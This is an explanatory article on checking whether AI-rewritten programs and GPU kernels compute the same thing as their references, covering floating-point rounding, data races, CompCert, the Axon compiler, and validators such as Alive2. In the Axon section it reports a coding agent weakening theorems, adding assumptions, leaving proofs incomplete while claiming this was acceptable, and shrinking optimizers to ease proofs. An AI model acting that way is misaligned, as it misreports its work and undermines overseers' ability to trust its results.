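# Translation validation and equivalence checking for AI-optimized code and GPU kernels

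## What it means for a rewritten program to compute the same thing

Equivalence checking means deciding whether two programs compute the same thing. Computer scientists have worked on it for more than half a century, largely because of compilers. A compiler translates the program a person wrote into a faster one in another language, which the person then runs without reading. Translation validation is one way to make that safe, by checking each translation separately after the compiler has produced it.

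Much of the new interest comes from artificial intelligence. AI models train and run mostly in GPU kernels, programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) in thousands of threads at once, and AI systems now write many of these kernels. Typically, an engineer starts with a slow, simple program that everyone trusts (the reference), and an AI agent writes a fast program to replace it (the rewrite). Somebody then has to decide whether to run the rewrite. People used to decide by reading the code, but *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now write low-level kernels faster than experts can verify them.

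### AI-written kernels in production

In an early case, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. The change made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as "a core component of our infrastructure".

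Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that searches through hundreds of candidate kernels for each job and optimizes code serving trillions of requests a day. Meta credits it with over 60% more throughput for one advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs and over 25% more training throughput for an advertising model on Meta's own chips. Meta automated this work because the combinations of hardware types, model architectures and operators require thousands of kernels, more than its specialists can tune. An engineer names the operator, the chip and the performance goal, and the system returns a "fully validated kernel, ready for production deployment". Meta's list of the steps in between includes no human review of the code.

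According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Anthropic's model wrote almost all the kernels needed to get prompt processing for one AI model working on AMD chips, which were unfamiliar hardware for the company. This took about three days, while such work had previously taken up to twelve months. Deployment can be automated too. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) includes a function that puts the fastest validated kernel directly into the open-source serving engines SGLang and vLLM without changing their code, so a kernel needs no approval beyond validation to run.

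Off-the-shelf agents looked weaker in a test at Alibaba. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operators from the company's production traffic. The best agent reached about 10% of the hardware's theoretical speed, and many of the "passing" answers just called existing routines in PyTorch, the standard AI programming library. The team also built its own agent with a search procedure and a library of optimization notes, which matched or beat hand-tuned kernels in a case study. This fits Meta's experience, where the production results come from a model inside a large search-and-test system and correctness is determined by that system.

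A faulty kernel can corrupt a language model's output without raising any error, and since many models may share one kernel, the damage can spread well beyond the program where someone first notices it. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classified 300 resolved bug reports from seven widely used kernel libraries and found that 53 (17.67%) concerned incorrect functionality rather than crashes, hangs or failed installations. This figure is a share of reported problems in libraries with human maintainers, not an estimate of how often AI-written kernels are wrong.

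### How a GPU runs a kernel

When a program launches a kernel, the GPU starts a grid of thread blocks, each with 128 to 1,024 threads. The hardware runs these threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each thread has private registers for its intermediate values. The threads in a block also have a small, fast shared memory of 48 to 256 kilobytes, depending on the chip. All blocks can access the larger, slower global memory. A typical block copies its piece of the input from global memory into shared memory, does the arithmetic there and in registers, and writes its piece of the output back to global memory.

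Threads run independently unless the programmer orders them. The usual tool is a barrier, an instruction at which each thread waits until all the others in the block have arrived. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, illustrate it with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

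Suppose four threads process four numbers, one each. Thread *i* computes $e^{x_i}$ and writes it into slot *i* of shared memory. All four threads wait at a barrier, then each adds up the four slots and divides its own value by the total. Without the barrier, thread 0 may read slot 1 before thread 1 has filled it, so the answer depends on which thread is faster. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location with nothing to order the accesses and at least one of them writes.

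Races are hard to find by running the program. Zhang and colleagues show an AI-written matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier. It can pass every test because, on a particular GPU, the threads may always finish reading the data before any of them overwrites it, even though the language doesn't guarantee that order. People make this mistake too. Driscoll and colleagues mention a widely cited GPU programming tutorial whose code relies on implicit synchronization within warps, which disappeared after version 9.0 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

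PyTorch code passes through several layers of software before it runs on a GPU. When a model calls an operator such as attention, a kernel library checks the shapes and types of the inputs, picks a kernel that suits them and the GPU, compiles it if no compiled version exists, and launches it. The kernel may be written in CUDA C++ or in a higher-level language such as Triton. On NVIDIA hardware, the compiler turns the source into PTX, the lowest-level instruction language that NVIDIA documents, and a closed assembler turns PTX into machine code. A check on PTX therefore covers mistakes made by the CUDA compiler but relies on the assembler being correct, while a check on the CUDA source relies on both being correct.

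### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating point: a sign, a fraction with a fixed number of bits, and a power of two. With $f$ fraction bits, the numbers available between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ lie $2^{e-f}$ apart, so the gaps double each time the size doubles. An addition or multiplication returns the available number nearest to the exact result. The difference is the rounding error. (If the exact result falls halfway between two neighbors, the standard rule takes the one whose last bit is 0.)

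Three formats matter most here.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | A running sum of ones gets stuck at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 256 |

The gaps between representable numbers explain the last column. In BF16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is exactly halfway between them and rounds back to 256, so adding more 1s one at a time never increases the total. BF16 has the wide range of FP32 but less precision than FP16, which has a narrower range. To avoid these rounding errors, kernels often multiply in a 16-bit format but keep the running total in FP32. If an agent moves the total to 16 bits as well without reporting it, the kernel uses fewer resources but gives badly wrong results on long sums.

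Rounding also breaks a rule of school arithmetic, that the grouping of a sum does not matter. Take 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 in FP32. The number 10⁸ lies between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, where neighbors are 2³ = 8 apart. Adding from the left,

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

Grouping the last two terms first, the exact value of −10⁸ + 1 is −99,999,999. The nearest available numbers are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the result rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 vanishes:

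$$10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 10^8 - 10^8 = 0.$$

Most of a kernel's speed comes from regrouping operations. A simple reference adds a long list from start to finish, while a rewrite splits the list among threads and then combines their partial sums. As Driscoll and colleagues observe, this is why the outputs of optimized kernels almost never match those of their references bit for bit.

### Five senses of "the same"

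Suppose the reference computes $(a+b)+c$ and the rewrite computes $a+(b+c)$. Whether they are the same depends on the definition of equivalence, and researchers in this field use at least five.

The strictest is identical bits: for every input, the rewrite's output matches the reference's exactly. Nobody has to pick a threshold, and anyone can compare two outputs in a moment. The regrouped sum fails, since 1 is not 0. Meta describes its correctness check as "bitwise accuracy against reference implementations", which, taken literally, would throw out most rewrites that regroup a sum. The same account also mentions a tool that checks "numerical correctness" against PyTorch, a phrase that usually implies some allowance for rounding, and Meta gives no threshold for it. (Identical bits also presupposes that the reference agrees with itself from one run to the next, and on GPUs it sometimes does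 not.)

A rewrite is a refinement of the reference program if the reference allows every behavior of the rewrite. This is looser than requiring identical bits only when the reference allows more than one behavior for the same input. If the reference fixes the order as $(a+b)+c$, it allows one result per input, and the regrouped sum $a+(b+c)$ fails again. If the reference instead lets three threads add their numbers to a shared total in any order, $b$ and $c$ may be added first, so the regrouped sum is a refinement. A rewrite may settle a choice that the reference leaves open, but it may not add new choices, so a rewrite with a data race that the reference lacks generally fails.

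Equality over the real numbers treats all arithmetic as exact. Here the regrouped sum passes for every input, by ordinary algebra. So does the softmax used in FlashAttention, a well-known fast attention kernel, which subtracts the largest input $m$ from every exponent:

$$\frac{e^{x_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{x_j - m}} = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Equality over the reals captures what programmers usually intend when they optimize a formula, but it ignores rounding, so an equivalent rewrite can behave better or worse than its reference in floating point. The plain softmax and the FlashAttention version are equal over the reals. But if an input is 100, $e^{100}$ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, too large for FP32, so the plain softmax divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the FlashAttention version returns sensible weights. A rewrite that adds 10⁸ to each input and then subtracts it also equals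 its reference over the reals, but in FP32 it turns every input between −4 and 4 into zero.

Nearly all tests check for closeness within a tolerance. They accept an output $y'$ in place of $y$ if $|y' - y|$ is at most some absolute amount plus some fraction of $|y|$. With 0.01 for both, the regrouped sum passes easily on inputs such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the two groupings differ by at most a few parts in ten million. It fails on 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1, because the outputs differ by 1 and the allowance is 0.02. The verdict therefore depends on the inputs as well as the program. A tolerance test can also miss real mistakes. Driscoll and colleagues describe an optimization that drops a clipping step, which limits values to a fixed range. Tests on inputs that stay near the range reveal no problem, but the model's accuracy falls. Small differences can also add up over successive rewrites. If an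 agent improves a kernel twenty times and tests each version only against the one before, the final version can be roughly twenty tolerances away from the reference. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark of kernels in production serving systems, also describes a loss of correctness that appears only at the scale of a whole model.

In the loosest sense, two training programs are equivalent if the models they produce are equally good, within the variation seen when training repeatedly with the reference program. The numbers computed during training can differ. A regrouped sum will probably pass, since changing the number of GPUs also regroups sums, but confirming this requires training runs. This is the sense that matters commercially. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models "whilst improving model quality".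 By that account, the new program was not equivalent to the old one in any of the five senses, though the difference was presumably acceptable to Klarna.

These senses are only roughly ordered from strict to loose. Bit-for-bit equality implies refinement, but equality over the reals and closeness within a tolerance can each hold without the other, as the 10⁸ trick and the missing clip show.

### Errors of the checker

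A checker is sound if it never passes a wrong rewrite (a false acceptance) and complete if it never refuses a correct one (a false rejection). Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that refuses everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. No checker can have both properties and also give an answer for every pair of programs, because equivalence is undecidable in general. Designers of sound checkers therefore restrict the programs they handle. Driscoll and colleagues require, among other things, that the number of threads and the sizes of all tensors (the arrays of numbers a kernel works on) be known in advance. With these restrictions, they prove their checker sound, and complete for a well-defined class of kernels. Zhang and colleagues insist on soundness but let completeness vary, so a kernel their system rejects is not necessarily wrong.

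Both words have meaning only relative to a chosen definition of "the same". Both checkers are sound for equality over the real numbers, so a kernel can pass either one and still lose all its precision in FP16.

Accepting an incorrect kernel is worse than rejecting a correct one, which usually leads to a retry or some lost speed. Searching through many candidates also makes a false acceptance more likely. If a test passes one bad kernel in a thousand, that may be tolerable for a person who submits one kernel. But if an agent submits 500 bad candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The search then selects the fastest kernel that passes, and kernels that skip part of the work tend to be fast.

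Even a sound checker depends on a trusted base, the set of assumptions that its certificate relies on but does not prove. Zhang and colleagues call this the trust boundary and list three assumptions for their system: that the mathematical model of the GPU matches the real one, that the formal version of the PyTorch reference matches PyTorch's actual semantics, and that the surrounding program places the inputs in memory as agreed. The software that checks the proof must also be correct.

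### Proving the translator, checking the translation, or testing

The most ambitious of three approaches is to prove the translator correct once, for every program it will ever receive. Users of such a verified compiler never need to check an individual output. This approach does not help directly with an AI agent, because nobody knows how to prove that a language model always writes correct kernels, and laboratories replace their models every few months anyway. A verified compiler could still translate the agent's kernel faithfully, but it would preserve any mistakes the agent had made.

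Translation validation checks each rewrite separately and needs only the two programs, so it works the same way whether an AI agent, a compiler or an engineer produced the new version. Every rewrite needs a new proof, which was impractical when people wrote the proofs by hand but is much less so when software finds them.

Testing runs both programs on sample inputs and compares the outputs, but it can cover only a small fraction of cases. A function of just two FP32 numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A real kernel takes millions of numbers, and its threads can interleave in more ways than anyone could enumerate. But a test runs on the actual chip, so it covers the chip's rounding and the closed assembler's output, which a proof over the real numbers does not. Zhang and colleagues use numerical tests alongside their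 proofs for the floating-point part.

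## CompCert, a compiler proved correct once for all programs

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does, whatever program it compiles. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, the French computer science institute, built it for safety-critical software such as the code in aircraft. Engineers working on such software had been turning off compiler optimizations and reviewing the generated assembly code by hand. The team wrote both the compiler and the proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of the proofs people write in it.

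### The preservation theorem

A compiled program takes different steps from its source, so the theorem compares only what an outside observer could see. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), calls this the program's behavior, $B$. It consists of the program's inputs and outputs in order, and whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation that could crash it, such as reading past the end of an array. $S \Downarrow B$ means that the source program $S$ can run with behavior $B$, and $C \Downarrow B$ means the same for the compiled program $C$.

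The obvious requirement is that $S$ and $C$ have exactly the same behaviors, but this is too strict. The C language allows several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and a compiler has to pick one. An optimizer may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, so that the source goes wrong and the compiled program doesn't. Leroy therefore relaxes the requirement:

$$S \text{ safe} \implies (\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B)$$

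Here "safe" means that none of the behaviors of $S$ goes wrong. This is refinement, with an exemption for programs that contain undefined behavior.

CompCert's versions of C and assembly are deterministic, so for given inputs each program has exactly one behavior. That lets Leroy turn the inner implication around and prove this:

$$\forall S, C, B \notin \text{Wrong}:\quad \text{Comp}(S) = \text{OK}(C) \,\land\, S \Downarrow B \implies C \Downarrow B$$

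In words, if compilation succeeds and the source program has a behavior that doesn't go wrong, the compiled program has that behavior too. The compiled program has only one behavior, so it can't do anything else. This version is easier to prove because we can follow the source program's execution step by step.

If the source reads past the end of an array, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the compiled program may do anything, including producing correct output in every test. CompCert narrows this exemption by defining some behavior that the C standard leaves open, such as the result of signed integer overflow, but out-of-bounds accesses still count as going wrong. The theorem also allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing code, so, as Leroy points out, a compiler that always failed would satisfy it.

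### Proving a chain of passes

CompCert translates C to assembly in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. The whole chain preserves behavior if each pass does, so Leroy's team could prove the passes correct one at a time.

The usual method is simulation. The prover defines a relation $\sim$ between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, and then shows that every step keeps the two programs related. In the simplest case, one step matches one step:

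$$s_1 \sim s_1' \;\text{ and }\; s_1 \xrightarrow{t} s_2 \;\implies\; \exists s_2':\; s_1' \xrightarrow{t} s_2' \;\text{ and }\; s_2 \sim s_2'$$

The label $t$ lists any input or output during the step. If the starting states are related, the match holds for the whole run by induction, so both programs perform the same inputs and outputs.

Most of the thought goes into choosing the relation. Register allocation, for example, replaces a program's variables, of which there may be any number, with the processor's few registers. Suppose a program reads the number 5 and the compiler puts all three of its variables in register r1:

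| Source step | Compiled step | Source variables afterwards | Still needed | r1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = read() | r1 = read() | x = 5 | x | 5 |
| y = x + 1 | r1 = r1 + 1 | x = 5, y = 6 | y | 6 |
| z = y * 2 | r1 = r1 * 2 | x = 5, y = 6, z = 12 | z | 12 |
| print(z) | print(r1) | x = 5, y = 6, z = 12 | none | 12 |

CompCert's relation requires a variable to equal its assigned register only if the program will still read that variable before overwriting it. After the second step, y is the only such variable, and it equals r1, so the relation holds in every row. A relation that required every variable to equal its register would fail after the second step, when x is 5 but its register, r1, is 6.

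CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq to develop. The compilation algorithms make up 14% of those lines and the proofs 76%. On a small set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran on average 12% slower than code compiled by GCC, the standard open-source compiler, at its second optimization level.

### A proved checker for an unproved optimizer

For some compiler passes, checking each result is easier than proving the algorithm correct. CompCert assigns registers by coloring a graph whose nodes are variables. An edge joins two variables whose values are needed at the same time, and these must get different colors, which stand for registers or memory slots. Good coloring heuristics are intricate, but checking a finished coloring only requires comparing the two colors at the ends of each edge. Leroy's team therefore left the heuristic unproved and proved that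 a small checker for its results is correct. If the check fails, compilation stops.

Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, applied this idea to instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. They wrote checkers for two scheduling methods and proved both in Coq. Such a verified validator comes with a theorem of the form

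$$\forall S, C:\quad \text{Validate}(S, C) = \text{true} \implies S \approx C$$

where $\approx$ stands for the preservation property above. One can then run any optimizer, keep its output if the validator returns true, and report an error otherwise. Leroy notes that this combination is itself a verified compiler, although nobody has proved anything about the optimizer.

This suits an AI optimizer because the theorem doesn't depend on where $C$ came from. It holds even if a language model guessed, reasoned badly or tuned its code to the tests, and a laboratory can switch models without changing the proof. The optimizer can also safely search through many candidates, since a sound checker never passes a wrong one as long as the formal definitions of the two languages are right.

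This approach works only for the kinds of rewrites a checker can recognize. A checker built to handle reordered instructions will reject a new algorithm, even a correct one, and AI agents that optimize kernels often try to change the algorithm.

### Random testing of compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert independently in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their variables at the end. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had a bug, and a majority vote usually showed which.

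Undefined behavior was the main obstacle. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of it, plus 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose between options. A random program that depended on any of these could print different checksums under two correct compilers. To avoid them, Csmith analyzes the program as it generates it, for instance by tracking where each pointer may point. It also adds runtime checks, such as safe wrappers around arithmetic that might overflow.

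In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC developers classified 25 of the reported bugs as release-blocking, their most urgent category.

About six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing passes, where all the other compilers had bugs. It did find six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at that time. One of them made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44,432, although the 16-bit offset field can't hold a value below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof still succeeded, and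 only the assembler caught the error.

CompCert also performed fewer optimizations than its competitors, which left fewer places for bugs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Csmith found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM with their optimizers switched off. Csmith didn't generate floating-point programs, which is a larger limitation for AI code because the six CPU-years of testing didn't cover the arithmetic that kernels mostly do.

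### Exact floating point

In *Verified compilation of floating-point computations*, Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues (2015) extended Flocq, a Coq library, to formalize IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point formats and rounding. They used the library to specify floating-point arithmetic in CompCert's source language and on its target processors, and proved that compilation preserves it. This made CompCert the first verified compiler that provably preserves the meaning of floating-point programs.

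Under this definition, a source program's additions happen in the order it specifies, each with its own rounding. If a compiler regrouped $(a+b)+c$ as $a+(b+c)$, the FP32 result for 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 would change from 1 to 0, which the source program never produces from these inputs. One such input makes the preservation theorem false, so the theorem cannot be proved for a pass that regroups sums.

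Kernels depend on regrouping additions so that they can run in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers in order takes 1,023 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before. If 512 threads add the numbers in pairs, then add those results in pairs, and so on, the same number of additions takes only ten rounds. CompCert can't make this change or lower the precision itself, because both can change the result. A programmer can still write the pairwise sum or the BF16 arithmetic into the source, and a compiler like CompCert would preserve it, but the theorem wouldn't cover whether that source matches the original loop.

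Verified compilers can also allow optimizations that change floating-point results. Becker, Rabe and colleagues note in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* that CompCert and CakeML, a verified compiler for the language ML, lacked "fast-math-style" optimizations, which mainstream compilers use to rearrange arithmetic as if it were exact. *Icing* adds them to CakeML by changing the meaning of the source program. The programmer marks where the compiler may apply certain rewrites, and the source then has several permitted results instead of one. A regrouped sum that produces one of these results is a refinement, so the usual simulation proofs work again. But this doesn't limit the error. If the source allows regrouping when adding 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1, then 0 and 1 are both correct results.

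### What the theorem leaves out

CompCert's theorem relates the source program to the compiled program, so mistakes already in the source remain, whether they were in the original reference or an AI agent introduced them in a rewrite.

The theorem also doesn't cover GPU code. CompCert compiles sequential programs for CPUs, and in 2009 Leroy listed shared-memory concurrency as future work. The theorem therefore can't rule out data races between a kernel's threads.

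Even for sequential C, Leroy listed four things users have to trust: the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language, the unproved parts such as the parser and assembler, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running compiler, and Coq itself. Leroy worried least about Coq, although proof checkers also have bugs. The definitions seemed the most delicate to Leroy, and the PowerPC offset bug was an error in them.

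### Axon, a verified compiler written by an AI agent

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a verified compiler called Axon in the proof assistant Lean under Rinard's supervision. Axon compiles a small language inspired by Fortran to assembly code for ARM processors. The agent wrote everything in 34 days, including the definitions of both languages, the compiler and the proofs. Of the 38,188 lines, 30,997 are theorems and their proofs. This isn't fairly comparable with CompCert's three person-years, because Axon's language is much simpler than C and the model had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in training.

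Two other projects suggest the same thing. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code to produce a 7,800-line proof for CertiRocq, another verified compiler, in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), De Moura had ten agents build a small verified language with five proved optimizations in a weekend, though the language runs in an interpreter and has no floating point.

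Axon uses both approaches. The agent proved the basic path from source to assembly once for all programs, and left the optimizations unproved. Each optimization must supply a certificate, a list of facts about the old and new programs that should imply they behave alike. A proved checker examines it, and if the certificate fails, Axon discards the optimization and keeps the previous version of the program. Besides refinement, the agent proved that Axon produces code for every well-formed source program, which rules out a compiler that always fails.

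One early optimization moved constant assignments out of loops. It wrongly assumed that a variable assigned a constant anywhere in a loop always keeps that value. The checker rejected the optimization for loops that assign several constants to one variable and accepted it for the rest, where it was correct. Later the agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables stay in registers and wrote the code within minutes. The rule made some programs run up to 1.85 times faster. Rinard used the code without reading it because no proof had to change.

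On 24 standard numerical benchmarks, Axon's optimized code was on average more than five times as fast as its unoptimized code, and 2.18 times slower than GNU Fortran's code at its second optimization level. Compiling was slow, taking 103 seconds in the worst case, against 0.14 seconds for GNU Fortran.

Axon's weak points are again in what its proofs assume. At one stage the compiler stored values in a register that macOS reserves. A test caught this, but the error could easily have survived a proof, because the formal model describes the processor and not the operating system. About 1,900 lines remain unverified, namely the two language definitions, the parser and the code that prints the assembly. The agent wrote those too, and Rinard only scanned them.

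One known error in the definitions concerns floating point. ARM processors can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds only the final result, and Axon's optimizer uses it. Axon's formal model treats the instruction as a rounded multiplication followed by a rounded addition. Take $a = 1 + 2^{-27}$ in 64-bit floating point and compute $a \cdot a + c$ with $c = -(1 + 2^{-26})$. The exact square is $1 + 2^{-26} + 2^{-54}$. Rounding it drops the last term, so the model's result is 0, while the processor keeps the term and returns $2^{-54}$, about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Turning on the optimizer can therefore change a program's output, even though Lean accepted a proof that it doesn't.

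When a proof got hard, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions, or left part of it unproved and claimed this was acceptable. Lean flags a missing part but accepts a proof of a weakened theorem, so someone has to read what the theorems state.

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) measured how much work a validator saves. A coding agent implemented the same three optimizations twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof of the optimizer.

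| Optimization | Agent time, with certificates | Agent time, fully proved | Human prompts, with certificates | Human prompts, fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 0:18 | 5:58 | 1 | 21 |
| The same, plus removing unused assignments | 1:05 | 8:11 | 7 | 37 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1:10 | 9:40 | 15 | 59 |

Times are in hours and minutes. Full proofs took roughly ten times as much effort as the certificate versions, or about four times as much if the certificate total includes the work of extending the shared checker. Here, too, the agent tried to make the proofs easier by having the optimizers do less. It first replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them, and at one point it handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. Rinard had to tell it to lift these restrictions. The proved optimizers also used slower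 algorithms, which were easier to reason about. On the largest benchmark, the proved version of the constant optimization took almost ten times as long to run as the unproved one, even when the unproved one's time included generating and checking the certificate.

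## Checking each translation, from Signal compilers to LLVM and AI-written proofs

Axon's optimizer has to justify each change with a certificate. Most compilers don't produce certificates, and neither does an AI agent that simply returns a faster kernel. The validators in this section have no certificates to check, so they have to infer why two programs agree.

### The first validators

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), introduced the idea of checking each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct. They were working on a European project for safety-critical embedded systems, and they objected to verified compilers because every change to a compiler, even a minor one, means redoing its proof, which discourages people from improving it.

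In their design, an analyzer compares the two programs and produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a run where the compiled program behaves differently. A separate checker then examines the proof. The checker is simple enough that a person can nearly verify it by reading it, so nobody has to trust the much larger analyzer.

They demonstrated this on one small program in Signal, a language for embedded controllers. The program reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The compiled C program does this in a loop, and partway through an iteration its variables don't correspond to anything in the Signal program. The proof is therefore a simulation, like CompCert's, that compares the two programs only at the end of each iteration. A tool can build such proofs automatically because this compiler always generates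 loops of the same shape. The three researchers had only one example, so they couldn't report a false-alarm rate. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, describes a fully automatic tool, CVT, that validated generated C code in the same project.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC without modifying the compiler. Necula's validator compares GCC's internal version of a program before and after each optimization pass. It uses symbolic evaluation, which means running the code with letters in place of unknown numbers. Here is a shortened variant of one of Necula's examples:

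| Before | After |
|---|---|
| p = 7 | u = n * 7 |
| q = n * p | v = 7 + n |
| r = p + n | return v + u |
| return r + q | |

The two versions use different names and a different number of instructions, but both return (7 + n) + (n * 7), so the validator accepts the change.

Loops need one more step. Suppose a loop computes $g \cdot i + 3$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and the optimizer avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value $r$ that starts at 3 and grows by $g$ each time. The validator has to discover that $r = g \cdot i + 3$ at the start of every iteration. This holds for $i = 0$. If it holds for some $i$, then the next value is

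$$r + g = (g \cdot i + 3) + g = g \cdot (i+1) + 3,$$

so it holds for $i + 1$ too. Necula's tool finds such relations by collecting equations from both programs and simplifying them with the same algebraic rules that GCC uses.

Necula tested the validator while compiling GCC and Linux. It handled most of the optimizations that GCC performs within a single function, and it found a known GCC bug. With the validator running, compilation took four times as long. False alarms were very rare for most optimizations, but for some they occurred in about 10% of functions. The validator also couldn't handle one of GCC's forms of loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body several times to save on jumps. Compiler developers hunting for bugs can tolerate a 10% rate because the validator points to the exact mismatch for them to inspect.

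This method would be harder to use on AI-written code. The validator matches branches in the two programs partly by the serial numbers that GCC attaches to instructions, which usually survive optimization. An agent's rewrite has no such numbers. Each GCC pass also makes only one limited kind of change, while an agent may change the algorithm, the memory layout and the order of operations at once.

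### Asking a solver for a counterexample

LLVM is a compiler framework that optimizes programs from many languages after their compilers translate them into a common intermediate language, LLVM IR. Alive2 is the standard validator for these optimizations. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) noted that Alive2's forerunner, Alive, worked only on small local rewrites and couldn't handle loops. Alive2 compares whole functions, and LLVM developers use it to check new optimizations before accepting them.

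Alive2 checks refinement, and the details depend on undefined behavior. As Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, explain, LLVM has two kinds. Immediate undefined behavior, such as dividing by zero, permits the program to do anything. Deferred undefined behavior, such as overflow in an addition marked as never overflowing, produces a special value called poison. Poison spreads to every result computed from it, and it causes immediate undefined behavior if the program needs a real value, for instance to choose a branch. The rules for each input are:

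| What the original function does | What the rewrite may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behavior | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, without triggering immediate undefined behavior |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, without triggering immediate undefined behavior |

Alive2 turns both functions into logical formulas over numbers of a fixed bit width. If a function has a loop, Alive2 replaces it with a fixed number of copies of the loop body. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be satisfied, to search for an input on which the rewrite breaks one of these rules. Any input the solver finds is a counterexample that a developer can test. If the solver proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct up to that number of loop iterations. If the solver runs out of time, Alive2 can't determine whether the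 rewrite is correct.

Take a function that returns whether x + 1 > x, and a rewrite that always returns true. Suppose x is a signed 32-bit number and the addition wraps around on overflow. Writing ⊕ for this addition, the solver has to satisfy

$$\exists x:\; x \oplus 1 \le x.$$

It finds x = 2,147,483,647, the largest such number. Adding 1 gives −2,147,483,648, so the original returns false and the rewrite is wrong. In C, however, signed overflow is undefined, so a C compiler can mark the addition as never overflowing. The original then returns poison for that one input, and the rewrite may return anything there. The solver now has to satisfy

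$$\exists x:\; x \ne 2^{31} - 1 \;\land\; x \oplus 1 \le x,$$

which is impossible, so the rewrite is valid.

Solvers usually handle such formulas by turning the arithmetic into Boolean circuits, which get very large for multiplication and division. Liao and colleagues give the example of replacing (x / y) · y ≤ x with true for unsigned numbers. This is correct because the division rounds down, but Alive2 ran for two hours at 32 bits without an answer. More time rarely helps. When Alive2's developers raised the limit from one minute to five, they got less than 5% more results. The bound on loops is a bigger problem for kernels, which may run a loop thousands of times. If Alive2 unrolls a loop eight times, it can't detect an error that first appears in the ninth iteration.

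Liao and colleagues ran Alive2 on 60 loop-free rewrites taken from LLVM's public repository, 30 correct and 30 wrong. It proved 20 of the correct ones and refuted 29 of the wrong ones, typically in about a tenth of a second. The other 11 runs timed out. The team deliberately chose half of the 60 rewrites to be hard for Alive2, so these figures understate how well it usually performs. It solved all 30 of the others within ten seconds.

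Even a simple tool can make the method useful. *GCC Translation Validation* (kristerw, 2022) describes a simple validator for GCC built on the same principle. It found a few GCC bugs just by checking how GCC compiled its own test suites.

### Negative zero and fast-math

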